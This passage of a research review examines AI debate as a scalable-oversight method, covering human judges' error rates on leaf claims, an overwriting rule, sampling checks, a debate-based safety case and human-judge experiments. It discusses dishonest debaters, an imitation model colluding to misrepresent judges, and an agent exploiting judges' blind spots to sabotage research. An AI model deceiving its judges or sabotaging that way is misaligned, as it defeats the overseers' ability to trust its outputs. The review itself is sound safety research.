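The first column is leaf accuracy, and the others are accuracy on the whole question. A judge who is right about three leaves in four almost never reaches a conclusion that needs all ten, but usually reaches one that needs any six of them. In a longer argument, where the conclusion needs all of a hundred leaves, the judge must be 99.9 per cent accurate on each to reach it 90 per cent of the time.

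These figures matter even for a debate that ends on one leaf, because the debate is meant to reach the verdict a judge would reach by settling every leaf. If that verdict would be wrong, a debate that works as intended will also be wrong.

The table assumes that errors on different leaves are independent. Suppose instead that all ten leaves depend on one concept, which the judge either understands or doesn't. A judge with 95 per cent accuracy then gets all ten right 95 per cent of the time and all ten wrong the other 5 per cent. The conclusion that needs all ten becomes more reliable, but the one that needs only six now fails one time in 20 instead of almost never. Extra evidence protects a conclusion only if the judge's errors about it are at least partly independent. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda, warns that an AI system could offer many pieces of evidence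 that look separate but come from a single source. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems' outputs to be more correlated than people's, because the systems share weights, data and training methods.

Asking several people about the same leaf has a similar limit. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, report a study at Google DeepMind in which unaided raters with web access checked single sentences for factual accuracy, outside any debate. Individual raters were right 75.1 per cent of the time, and the majority, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right 80.6 per cent of the time. If five raters with the same individual accuracy erred independently, their majority would be right about 90 per cent of the time.

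Errors that cluster on the same sentences would explain this. Suppose that for four-fifths of the sentences, seven in eight raters are right, but for the remaining fifth only one in four is. The average rater is then right 75 per cent of the time, and a majority of five about 81 per cent. Hiring more raters would not help, because the majority of a very large panel would be right about every sentence in the first group and wrong about every sentence in the second, for a score of 80 per cent.

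The scoring may explain part of the gap, though. Jain and colleagues marked every tie as "Inaccurate", which is a mistake whenever the sentence was accurate, and six independent raters of this quality would tie on about 13 per cent of sentences. Raters could also reject a sentence under any of several labels, such as "Unsupported" and "Disputed", which all counted as inaccurate. If the votes for each label were counted separately, two raters who called a sentence accurate could outvote three who rejected it under three different labels. So the result suggests that errors cluster but doesn't measure how much. A direct measurement would compare how often two raters get the same sentence wrong with how often they would if their errors were independent.

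UK AISI describes judges' biases as highly correlated between people and over time. If so, neither asking more people nor asking the same person again later will help much. Its proposals include weighting raters' answers by confidence and letting raters discuss a question before answering. Both could make a group more accurate, but discussion could also spread one person's mistake to the others.

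### The judge as an oracle

Irving's post represents the judge as a human oracle, H, which takes questions from a set X and returns answers from a set Y. People are inconsistent and may answer the same question differently at different times, so H assigns each question a probability distribution over the possible answers. Irving writes this as H: X → ΔY, where ΔY is the set of all such distributions.

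Debate is a shortcut for a procedure called M, which would put every leaf question to the human judge, H, and combine the answers. Debate is only worth using if the result, M(H), is safe despite H's mistakes. M can handle random errors by repeating the same question many times, but systematic errors require different questions. For example, if judges trust official deadlines too much, M might replace the question of whether a passport will arrive on time with the question of how many recent applicants got theirs within two weeks.

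Irving thinks this is a lot to ask of M. He considers a more realistic starting point, in which designers have a procedure that would be safe with a perfect judge and want to make it safe with a flawed one. To do this they need some limit on how flawed the judge is. He proposes the following assumption:

Pr(H is wrong about x) ≤ ε, for a question x drawn at random from μ

Here μ is a specified mix of questions and ε is a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.01. The assumption limits how many errors the judge makes, but not which questions they fall on. If designers already know that people misjudge a certain kind of question, they can try to handle those questions separately.

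### Letting one debater overwrite answers

UK AISI proposes an extra rule to protect a debate against these unknown errors. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to show that it is false. Bob marks a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of μ. Whenever H is asked a marked question during the debate, Bob may replace H's answer with any other.

Suppose the statement is false and Alice would win because of the judge's mistakes. By assumption, those mistakes affect at most a fraction ε of questions. Bob can mark exactly those questions and supply the right answers, so Alice loses. This requires Bob, but not the designers, to know where the mistakes are.

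If the statement is true, a dishonest Bob can use the same power to replace right answers with wrong ones. Alice then wins only if her argument survives every set of changes the rule allows. Bob can break an argument that needs all ten of its leaves by overwriting just one. Alice needs an argument with independent lines of support, so that losing some of them doesn't matter. For debaters with unlimited computing power, Irving states that Alice can win if and only if such an argument exists.

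An honest Alice may need a wider margin than ε suggests. The judge's mistakes and Bob's replacements can affect different questions, so with ε at 1 per cent, up to 2 per cent of the answers could be wrong. The rule therefore guards against false conclusions but also rejects some true ones. When Alice loses, the statement may be false, or it may be true but have no argument strong enough to survive Bob's changes.

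Bob has to decide in advance about every question that might come up, but a complete list would be far too long to write down. The proposed solution, which is similar to cross-examination, is to save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, after the debaters have seen the main question. To find out whether Bob has marked a question, the system asks Cliff and then resets him, so that his answer can't depend on what came before. It also tests Cliff on random questions from μ. If the limit is 1 per cent, he should mark about ten in a thousand.

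Cliff must therefore work out which answers will matter before the debate begins. Irving suggests building up Cliff's decisions as the debate moves down the tree, but doesn't know how, because different branches can lead to the same question. Real debaters also have limited computing power, so Bob could overwrite only sets of answers that he can describe efficiently. If the judge's mistakes follow no pattern that Bob can describe, he may be unable to correct them all. In UK AISI's newer form of debate, the opponent gives each subclaim a probability. UK AISI lists as a related open problem whether this opponent could block questions that exploit human bias.

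### Which questions the limit covers

So far, μ could be any mix of questions, such as those people normally receive (Irving's "natural distribution") or those trained debaters bring to the leaves (his "induced distribution"). Developers can observe the induced distribution but may not know the natural one. In either case, the limit on the judge's errors remains an assumption.

The choice makes a large difference to the overwriting rule. Suppose judges are wrong about 1 per cent of ordinary questions but 30 per cent of the questions that trained debaters bring them. If Bob may overwrite the answers to 1 per cent of the debaters' questions, he can't correct nearly enough mistakes, and a dishonest Alice can win. If the limit is instead 1 per cent of the questions people normally hear, the debaters' questions could be so unusual that all of them together fall under it. Bob could then overwrite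 every answer in the debate, and an honest Alice would lose.

For debate to be safe, the limit on the judge's error rate has to hold for the questions that reach the judge in debates. Training changes those questions, so an error rate measured early in training could underestimate the rate at the end.

### Whether anyone can measure the error rate

Irving wants an assumption about judges that experiments can verify. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how an experiment could verify ε when many of the questions meant for the judge have no known answers to compare with the judge's.

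Irving replied with two partial solutions. The first is to use a team with more expertise and time, which can sometimes give better answers. If developers know μ, which he calls hard, they can compare the judges' answers with the team's. This would reveal mistakes that the team doesn't share, but not a bias that affects both groups. The second is to raise ε until the system stops making progress on a task that developers care about, such as safety research, and then lower it slightly. Irving admits that this "isn't amazing". It finds the largest error rate that the scheme can tolerate, which may be lower than people's error rate.

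Wei Dai's other objection would apply even if developers knew ε exactly. He imagines replacing the human judge with a halting oracle, a device that can always determine whether a computer program will eventually stop, which no ordinary program can do for every case. Alice and Bob debate whether a program, T, will stop. Alice may want to ask the oracle about T or programs related to it. But μ gives equal weight to all possible programs, and the ones she would ask about are a tiny fraction of the total, so Bob can overwrite every answer that would help her. She can then win only by proving the result without the oracle.

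The example depends on Bob choosing what to overwrite after seeing the main question. Wei Dai asked whether this was right, and the procedure with Cliff does work that way. Irving's reply didn't address the example.

The same thing could happen with human judges. In Li and colleagues' example, Alice claims that 66 of 99 published papers support her, and a majority is enough. If μ covers a million questions about papers, a 1 per cent limit lets Bob overwrite 10,000 answers, and he needs to overwrite only 17 to remove her majority. Those 17 are about a sixth of the papers in Alice's argument, but Bob's limit is a percentage of all the questions μ covers.

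Designers could instead measure the limit within each argument. Bob could then change only a small share of the 99 answers, and Alice would be safe as long as he changed no more than 16. But this requires a much stronger assumption about people, that judges are wrong about few of the questions in each argument and not just few questions overall. If one false belief affects 17 of the 66 papers, the argument fails however good the judges are elsewhere.

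Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, thinks that a single number is too crude a model of human error. People make more mistakes when they are ill, tired, rushed or manipulated, and manipulation pushes their answers in a predictable direction. The assumption makes it unnecessary to model these causes, because it allows the errors to fall anywhere. But Alice then needs as wide a margin against a tired judge's scattered mistakes as against mistakes that a debater has deliberately exploited.

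### Checking a sample of the answers

In the theoretical paper *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) call a computation robust if its result stays the same when any small fraction, ε, of the oracle's answers within that computation change. They argue that this is a natural requirement when the oracle is a person, because human judgement is error-prone and a result that depends on a few particular answers doesn't mean much.

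Robustness also allows the scheme to drop the second debater. A single AI system commits to a list of every answer it says the oracle would give, and proves that its conclusion follows from them. A person or program then checks the list by asking the oracle a random sample of the questions. If the conclusion is false, more than a fraction ε of the answers must be wrong. If ε is 1 per cent, a sample of 200 questions will then include at least one wrong answer about 87 per cent of the time.

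In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) reduce the work further by resetting the AI system to a saved state between questions, so that it can't adjust one answer to fit another. In a small test, the oracle was a program that recognises handwritten digits from six pixels, as in the first debate experiment. The largest computation consulted the oracle 67 million times, but checking a computation typically took about 76 queries. No people took part, so the test measured how many queries checking needs, not how accurately humans answer them.

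Both papers define the correct result as the one that follows from the oracle's answers. Sampling can therefore reveal that the AI system has misreported what the judge would say, but not that the judge is mistaken. Robustness also gives some protection against the judge's mistakes. If the judge would be wrong about no more than a fraction ε of the questions in the computation, correcting those answers wouldn't change the result. Beyond that fraction, the proof can confirm a false conclusion, and a larger sample won't help because the judge will repeat the same mistakes.

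Random errors cause a different problem, because the proofs assume an oracle that always answers the same question in the same way. If a person made the 76 checks with a 1 per cent chance of a random error on each, at least one check would go wrong 53 per cent of the time, and an honest system would then fail the test. The designers would have to put each question to several people or allow a few mismatches.

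*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, by Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), describes an earlier debate procedure that allows for random error. Its oracle gives a fresh, independent answer each time, and the verifier settles a dispute by averaging many answers to one question. The number of answers required depends on K, a limit on how far the final result can shift when the oracle's probabilities shift. With K equal to 1, the formula calls for at least about 20 million answers. The formula has to cover the worst case, so a practical scheme might need far fewer. Averaging removes only random error, however many answers the verifier collects.

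Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust by rephrasing questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. Rephrasing helps if the mistake comes from the wording, and a majority helps if people make different mistakes. Neither corrects a widespread misconception. Chen and colleagues leave open which real oversight tasks are robust.

UK AISI expects most real computations to include at least one step with no margin for error. For example, an AI system might first interpret a vague question and then gather evidence to answer it. If it misinterprets the question, the answer could be wrong however much evidence it gathers. UK AISI asks whether ideas from error correction, which engineers use to build reliable computations from unreliable parts, could work for arguments in ordinary language.

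The debate rules of Li and colleagues penalise fragile arguments and rely on a measure of how easily a few wrong subclaims could overturn a conclusion. The measure is 4 for a majority argument in which two-thirds of the subclaims support the conclusion, and n for an argument that needs all n of its subclaims. If the measure is ρ at each of d levels, Bob has at least a 1 in ρᵈ chance of catching a lying Alice in one run. Li and colleagues also prove that no scheme that treats human judgement as a black box can do much better.

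The rules don't provide a similar margin for the last human answer, which decides the run on its own. With three levels of majority argument, a lying Alice may lose only 1 run in 64, or 1.6 per cent. If judges wrongly reject 2 per cent of true leaves, an honest Alice will lose more than 1.6 per cent of runs. If they also wrongly accept 2 per cent of false leaves, the liar will lose about 3.5 per cent of runs instead of 1.6. Developers could still tell an honest Alice from a lying one, but they would need to know the judges' error rate and run many more debates.

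### What a safety case needs from people

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does AI research for its developer inside a sealed data centre. The case is meant to show that debate training has made the agent correct in all but a small fraction of cases. It depends on the people who judge the leaves and on the model that imitates them for most of the training.

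Buhl and colleagues require a limit on each source of systematic error. The judges must not depart too far from the truth, and the model that imitates them must not depart too far from the judges. The model could be worse than the judges, and the main worry is that it might deliberately misrepresent them, perhaps in collusion with the system in training. Tests showing that the model can't carry out such deception would be evidence that it isn't doing so, but a model good enough to imitate the judges may also be capable of deception.

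Evidence about human judges would come from trial debates. In mathematics, researchers can compare judges' verdicts with known answers, but judges who do well there may do worse on subjects where nobody can check the answers. For those subjects, researchers could check whether the verdicts look reasonable and whether they show known biases, but this would miss undiscovered biases. It is also unclear how much systematic error the scheme could tolerate. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure. They exclude questions that involve value judgements and expect less moral and emotional bias in AI research than elsewhere, but they still expect errors of reasoning.

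Accurate leaf answers would not be enough either. A dishonest argument could use one word in different senses in different subclaims, and a judge who sees only the leaves might not notice. The form of debate in this safety case doesn't include cross-examination to expose the change in meaning.

The plan also limits the harm from the remaining errors. Buhl and colleagues assume that every wrong answer does as much damage as possible, as if the agent were exploiting the judge's blind spots on purpose. They try to show that serious sabotage would take more bad actions than the agent could get away with before the developers reset the data centre. For example, if the agent takes 1,000 actions between resets and 1 per cent are expected to be bad, sabotage must require many more than ten bad actions. The agent's final research paper must also pass several separate debates before anyone relies on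 it. Repeating the debates helps against chance failures, but a false claim that the judge reliably accepts could pass every time.

This protection works only where a few mistakes can't cause a disaster. UK AISI says the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't meet that condition.

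## How often judges of debates and consultancies reach the right answer

People who judge a debate between two answers usually do better than guessing. In the four main experiments since 2023, judges reached the right verdict in 58 to 88 per cent of debates, where guessing would give 50. These figures measure accuracy on the whole question, and nobody scored the leaf claims separately. But two of the research teams recorded why judges went wrong, which gives a rough idea of how often judges misread the evidence and how often they never saw it.

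### Arguments that made no difference

Two experiments published in 2022 gave little support for debate. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested debate in its shortest form. It used hard multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, a collection based on long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Professional writers read a story, wrote a short argument for one of two answers and chose up to three extracts to support it. When a judge picked the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned 10 cents if it was right and 50 cents if it was wrong. The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who could see the whole story but had 90 seconds to decide.

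Judges did better with the extracts, but adding the arguments did not improve their accuracy further. For about half of the questions, the wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers in earlier tests. On these, judges were right 68.0 per cent of the time with the story alone, 73.3 per cent when the extracts were added, and 71.7 per cent when the extracts and the arguments were added. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 judges said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading.

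Because neither writer had answered the other, the same group added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). The 16 judges, the better half of a trial group, had up to five minutes for each decision and could abstain. After both rounds they were right 72.2 per cent of the time and wrong 20.7 per cent, compared with 74.8 per cent and 17.5 per cent when they had only the extracts. The differences were small enough to be due to chance, and they disappeared when the researchers gave judges a stronger incentive to abstain if unsure.

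One question shows what a leaf claim looks like in these debates. The judge has to decide whether an alien ship is mainly concerned with delivering its human passengers unharmed to its masters or to bounty hunters. Both writers quoted a line in which the ship says its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The writer defending the bounty hunter answer called this typical of bounty hunters. The counter-argument included another line, in which the ship says its masters only want to question and examine the passengers. Nobody disputes the wording of either quote, so the judge has to decide what they show, and a judge who had seen only the first could reasonably get this wrong.

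These results are weak evidence against debate, because the judges didn't depend on the debaters. They could search the story themselves, and clicking on an extract took them to its place in the story. An overseer of a very capable AI system would often be unable to check claims this way.

### Judges who could not see the story

Michael and colleagues used questions from the same collection, but the judge never saw the story, only what the debaters said and quoted from it. Most of the debaters belonged to New York University's debating team. Debaters could write 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be quotes. The judge could ask questions and decide when to stop, but lost a few points for each extra round.

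Judges were right in 84 per cent of 154 debates and 74 per cent of 96 consultancies. If the two formats were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time. The debates were also shorter and on average revealed only 3.5 per cent of the story.

Even a perfect judge would not have scored 100 per cent, because some of the official answers were doubtful. When debaters rated the official answers after each debate, they considered about 3 per cent wrong and another 10 per cent completely arguable. Michael and colleagues counted each arguable question as a coin toss and estimated a ceiling of 92.5 per cent, 8.5 points above the judges' score.

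The choice of questions probably lowered the score too. Michael and colleagues left out questions that a sentence or two of the story could settle. Those were the questions on which a single quote could most easily have decided the debate, and they are the closest to the ideal leaf claim. The 84 per cent therefore comes from debates in which the judge usually had to combine several pieces of evidence.

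Some judges did much better than others. The two best were right in all 36 debates they judged between them, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90 per cent of the time. Picking the best judges after seeing their results exaggerates their ability, but the results give some support to the hope of finding "superjudges". When judges were at least 95 per cent sure of a verdict in a debate, they were right only 88 per cent of the time.

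A second experiment with hidden stories, reported in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), used AI debaters. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model released in 2023, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the researchers used the one that a model rated most persuasive. Each debate lasted three rounds. The 21 judges were chosen from 30 for how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions, and they gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. They were right 88 per cent of the time in debates and 78 per cent of the time in consultancies. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60 per cent of the time.

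Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy in these debates. This is surprising because questions should steer the debate towards whatever the judge is least sure about. It also weakens one explanation Michael and colleagues gave for doing better than Parrish and colleagues, which was that their judges could ask questions.

Both experiments are now old as evidence about AI debaters. When Michael and colleagues tried GPT-4 as a consultant, judges were right 87 per cent of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74 per cent when it argued for the right one. GPT-4 lied so badly that judges could tell. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40 per cent of the time. Today's models are far more capable, so judges may not be as accurate against them as they were against GPT-4 Turbo.

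### Who made the mistake

Both teams reread the transcripts behind the wrong verdicts and noted what had gone wrong. The table gives the main causes in debates. A verdict can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100 per cent. A dash means the team did not use that category. The percentages are consistent with 24 wrong verdicts in the first experiment and 57 in the second.

| Cause of a wrong verdict in a debate | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
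|---|---|---|
| Judge overlooked or misread a clear argument or piece of evidence | 38% | 25% |
| Judge followed a false intuition | 29% | 5% |
| Judge misunderstood the question | 17% | – |
| Judge made an invalid inference | – | 2% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | – |
| Honest debater left out or chose poor evidence | 46% | 67% |
| Honest debater did not answer the opponent | 21% | 26% |
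| Quotes could not easily show the right answer | – | 26% |
| Story only implied the right answer | 4% | 14% |
| Question was faulty | 13% | – |

A judge at a leaf could make mistakes such as oversights, false intuitions, misunderstood questions and invalid inferences. In the first experiment, oversights contributed to 9 wrong verdicts. Adding false intuitions and misunderstood questions brings the total to at most 20, since some verdicts may have had more than one of these causes. Such mistakes therefore contributed to wrong verdicts in 6 to 13 per cent of the 154 debates. The same calculation for Khan and colleagues gives 14 to 18 wrong verdicts in roughly 480 debates, or 3 to 4 per cent.

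The rate may be lower because Khan and colleagues screened their judges and ran every debate for three rounds, so judges could not stop after the first. Skilled human debaters may also have been better than GPT-4 Turbo at finding an intuition to exploit.

Neither range measures how often judges get leaf claims wrong. The teams looked only at wrong verdicts, and a judge who misreads a quote may still pick the right answer, so there could be more misreadings than they counted. But these judges read whole transcripts, and someone who overlooks a line among 900 words might read it correctly if it were the only thing to judge.

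The most common failure in debates was still that the honest debater chose evidence poorly. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, often repeated a quote it had already used instead of showing the judge a new one. A better debater would have made fewer of these mistakes but would also have been better at lying. Michael and colleagues point out that the dishonest debaters in their study may have missed strategies that would have worked.

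Missing evidence matters even more in consultancies. In 52 per cent of the wrong verdicts in the first experiment and 74 per cent in the second, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. Such a judge can interpret every quote correctly and still be wrong, because the consultant chose them all. The judge also can't tell an honest consultant, who has no contrary evidence to show, from a dishonest one who is hiding some. Much of debate's advantage in these experiments therefore comes from getting evidence to the judge, so we can learn little from it about whether people judge small claims well.

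### What a certified quote leaves to the judge

In both experiments, software verified that the quotes were word for word, so judges had to decide only what a quote meant and whether it supported an answer.

Certifying quotes removes one kind of leaf claim. In the holiday debate, the judge would no longer have to trust Bob about what the passport office's page says. But a certified quote can still mislead when it is taken out of context. A debater might quote a character in a story without mentioning that the character is lying, and a judge who can't see the story could learn this only from the opponent.

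Much of the judges' accuracy seems to have come from the quotes. When Khan and colleagues surveyed their human judges partway through the project, 81 per cent of the 16 who replied said they relied mostly on quotes. The researchers also varied whether debaters could use quotes, arguments or both, but only with AI judges. These judges were most accurate with quotes alone, less accurate with both, and least accurate with arguments alone. Parrish and colleagues had found a similar pattern in people, who benefited from extracts but not from arguments.

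Khan and colleagues accept that their results apply only where debaters can show the judge verified evidence. Without it, a debater defending the wrong answer could make up a different story in which that answer is right, and the judge could not tell. Their judges also assessed whole transcripts, whereas in the original proposal the judge assesses one small part of the argument.

### Claims that people already have views on

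The judges in the debates that Michael and colleagues ran had not heard of the stories being debated, and in 91 per cent of the debates the judge began with a probability between 45 and 55 per cent for each answer. Overseers will often start with stronger views, and Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested what happens when they do.

The judges were 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They assessed claims that experts had already checked against journal articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. The judges first marked each claim true or false, then went through three rounds of debate or consultancy, in which they could ask questions. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which had reference material and cited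 it. The table shows how often judges were right before and after 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Judges' views on COVID-19 | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points among both sceptics and people with mainstream views. It beat consultancy by 15 points in the mainstream group, mostly because consultancy made that group less accurate. Its advantage over consultancy was under 5 points among sceptics, which could be due to chance.

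A single consultant can easily change a judge's mind. When a judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, the judge kept it only 49 per cent of the time. When a judge started with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, the judge switched 75 per cent of the time, so the truth had some advantage. An opponent offers some protection against being misled. Among people with mainstream views, 23 per cent of consultancies turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 9 per cent of debates.

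These claims are more like leaf claims than the story questions are. Each is a single sentence that is either true or false, and a debate about health policy could easily end on one like it. Judges got 63 per cent of them right unaided and still got three in ten wrong after a debate, so a short claim can still be hard to judge. But Rahman and colleagues chose claims that are hard for non-experts, and a debater at the end of a real argument tree might split such a claim again, for example by asking what a particular study of masks measured. Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges, so those results don't show how well people judge such claims.

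### Debates without a source to quote

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported five experiments with 507 people recruited online. The experiments covered ten scientific and technical developments, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and images of black holes. For each development, the researchers wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Participants said which statement they believed and how confident they were, then went through a debate or consultancy and answered again. The researchers told them not to look anything up.

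The debaters were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and they had no hidden source to quote from. Each took three turns of up to 100 words. In the main experiment, 92 people judged the same pair of statements before and after a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. A separate group of 80 went through consultancies, each with a single adviser. Their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change small enough to be due to chance, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

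One debate was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned such flights and so held back an existing market. The false one was that the government paid for exploratory research and then concluded that such flights were not viable. The first debater pointed out that Concorde, a British and French supersonic airliner, began commercial service in 1976. The second replied that a government cannot ban something that doesn't exist. The debate had narrowed to the simple question of whether a supersonic airliner ever carried passengers, which anyone with a search engine could answer in seconds. A judge who had never heard of Concorde and could not look it up had only the debaters' conflicting claims to go on.

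The judges' starting beliefs made a large difference. Carro and colleagues had also asked participants general questions about each subject, such as whether people have ever built supersonic aircraft.

| General belief about the subject | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| True (47 people) | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| False (45 people) | 20.0% | 44.4% |

Debate helped most where people had been most mistaken, although they also had the most room to improve. After the debate, 19 people moved from the wrong statement to the right one, and 4 moved the other way. But more than half of those who started with a false general belief still chose the false statement. These results suggest that if a dispute ends on a claim that contradicts what the judge believes, the judge may well get it wrong.

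The experiment is good evidence that debate moved judges in the right direction, but weak evidence that they could tell which statement was true. They started below the 50 per cent that guessing would give, and guessing could easily produce their later score of 53 right answers out of 92. The answers themselves are also somewhat uncertain, because the researchers wrote the statements from reliable sources but did not ask specialists to check them.

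In another experiment, 89 people read a debate about one pair of statements and then judged a different pair on the same subject. Someone who had read about the ban on supersonic flights might then judge whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial or a test flight. The judges were right 58.4 per cent of the time, which was again too close to chance to show that they had learned something they could apply to a different pair.

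### Juries

Combining several judges' answers can offset their random errors. Carro and colleagues tested this by forming 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate. They formed the groups after collecting the answers, so the members never met. With votes weighted by stated confidence, the groups were right 45.8 per cent of the time before the debate and 65.3 per cent after it. With a simple majority, accuracy rose from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent.

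Most of that improvement came from the debate, not the voting. In the experiments that supplied the groups, individual judges were right between 54 and 63 per cent of the time after the debate. A small jury can't do much better than its members when they are this close to guessing. Three independent judges who are each right 59 per cent of the time reach a correct majority only 63 per cent of the time.

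Pooling judges' verdicts helped more when the judges had verified quotes. Khan and colleagues pooled up to six verdicts on the same question, weighted by confidence, and accuracy in debates rose from 88 per cent to between 95 and 98 per cent. If the judges had made their mistakes independently, accuracy would have reached nearly 99 per cent. Most of the errors in those debates were therefore random, and few questions fooled most of the judges. But there were only 47 questions, so each accounts for about two percentage points. The pooled verdicts could also come from different debates on the same question, and Khan and colleagues leave open whether pooling made up for mistakes by the judges or by honest debaters who argued badly in some of the debates.

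Discussing a debate in small groups did not make judges more accurate in a study by Carro and colleagues. After people read a debate and talked about it for three to ten minutes, their accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. When people discussed the debate with two AI models, their accuracy rose by three points, which could be due to chance.

Confidence can still help to identify the better verdicts. Khan and colleagues found that, in debates where the judge could not ask questions, verdicts given with at least 75 per cent confidence were right 94 per cent of the time. About two-thirds of verdicts met that threshold. In Carro and colleagues' debates, where judges had no verified evidence, verdicts that met the same threshold were right 74 per cent of the time. A developer could discard the less confident verdicts in both settings, but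 about a quarter of those kept in the second would be wrong.

### Why 84 per cent and 57.6 per cent do not conflict

The two figures come from different tasks. Judges in the first experiment had a certified quote and had to work out what it showed. In the more recent experiment, judges often had to decide whether something had really happened, based only on their prior beliefs and how plausible each debater sounded.

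| Experiment | What the judge could rely on | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Certified quotes from a hidden story | About 50% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Certified quotes from a hidden story | 60% (a separate test) | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debaters' citations of reference material | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debaters' statements alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |

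Final accuracy was highest where the evidence was easiest to trust, which fits Khan and colleagues' finding that AI judges became less accurate without quotes. But evidence can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy rose by 16 points in Carro and colleagues' debates, where the judges had no sources, and by only 7 points in Rahman and colleagues' debates, where the debaters cited sources. People may have held firmer views about COVID-19 than about subjects they had rarely thought about, and Carro and colleagues' judges started from lower accuracy.

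The experiments differed in other ways too. Michael and colleagues' judges were mostly experienced debaters who learned the right answer after every debate, so they could improve with practice. They could also ask for more evidence and continue until they were satisfied. Carro and colleagues' judges each read one short debate and could not reply. To measure how much the certified quotes contribute, researchers would have to run the same debates with the same kind of judges and change only whether software checks the quotes.

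The comparison suggests that the judge of a debate needs a way to check even a small claim without relying on the debaters' honesty. Software can provide this when the dispute is about a document, but if it is about the world, the judge may need to search for sources, run a test or ask a specialist.

### Measuring the last step by itself

An experiment on leaf accuracy would have to score the judge's answers to both the main question and the last disputed claim in every debate. The rules would make the debaters narrow their dispute to one claim, and people who had read the whole source, but not the debate, would establish whether that claim was true. The judge could be right or wrong on each answer, so each debate would have one of four outcomes.

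| | Main verdict right | Main verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Leaf answer right** | The debate worked as intended | The dispute took a wrong branch, or the deciding evidence never came up |
| **Leaf answer wrong** | The judge was lucky or relied on something else | The judge may have failed at the last step |

Existing experiments record only whether the main verdict was right, so they can't separate the two rows.

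Several judges should settle each leaf independently, which would show whether their errors are random or systematic. A second group could judge the same leaves with all the relevant parts of the source in front of them. If this group did much better, the debaters' choice of evidence would be causing the errors. If it did equally badly, people would be misjudging the claim itself. The experiment would need about 450 leaves to measure accuracy of around 95 per cent to within two points.

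Ought has already had people judge single steps of an argument. A cheap version of the full experiment could use the debate transcripts that Michael and colleagues have published. Researchers could take the last disputed quote from each of the 154 human debates, ask new judges what it shows, and compare their answers with those of people who have read the story. The debaters were free to argue about several things at once, so someone would have to decide which quote the dispute depended on. If the new judges interpreted 95 per cent of the quotes correctly, the estimate of their accuracy would be within three or four percentage points of the true figure.

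## Judging one step of an argument by itself

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) is the experiment that comes closest to testing leaf claims directly. Each judge saw one step of an argument about a film review, without the review or the rest of the argument. The main results describe whole arguments, but the individual judgments also give some idea of how well people judge a single step.

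### Film reviews, one step at a time

A member of Ought's staff, acting as the expert, read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. One claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built an argument tree for the claim, whether or not it was true, with a few subclaims, each supported by short quotes from the review. A second expert who had read the review tried to undermine each step, but could do so only by adding more quotes.

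At the top of the tree, the judge had to assume the subclaims were true and rate from 0 to 100 per cent how likely they made the main claim. At the bottom, the judge saw one subclaim with the quotes for and against it, and rated how likely it was to be true. At least four people judged each step. The scheme accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

Ought analysed 49 of these trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. The trees contained 207 steps, about four each, and received 1,552 judgments. Ought also showed people the main claims without any argument, to check that they couldn't guess the answers. People couldn't guess them, and their median answer was 50 per cent for both true and false claims.

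To turn several people's percentages into a pass or a fail, Ought had to choose which answer to count, such as the median or one near the bottom of the range, and how high it must be. The choice made a large difference. All the results in this table are for whole arguments.

| Answer that counts | Must be above | Accepted claims that were true (precision) | True claims accepted (recall) | All claims classified correctly (accuracy) |
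|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the lowest (1st percentile) | 23% | 91% | 42% | 69% |
| Close to the lowest (1st percentile) | 29% | 90% | 38% | 67% |
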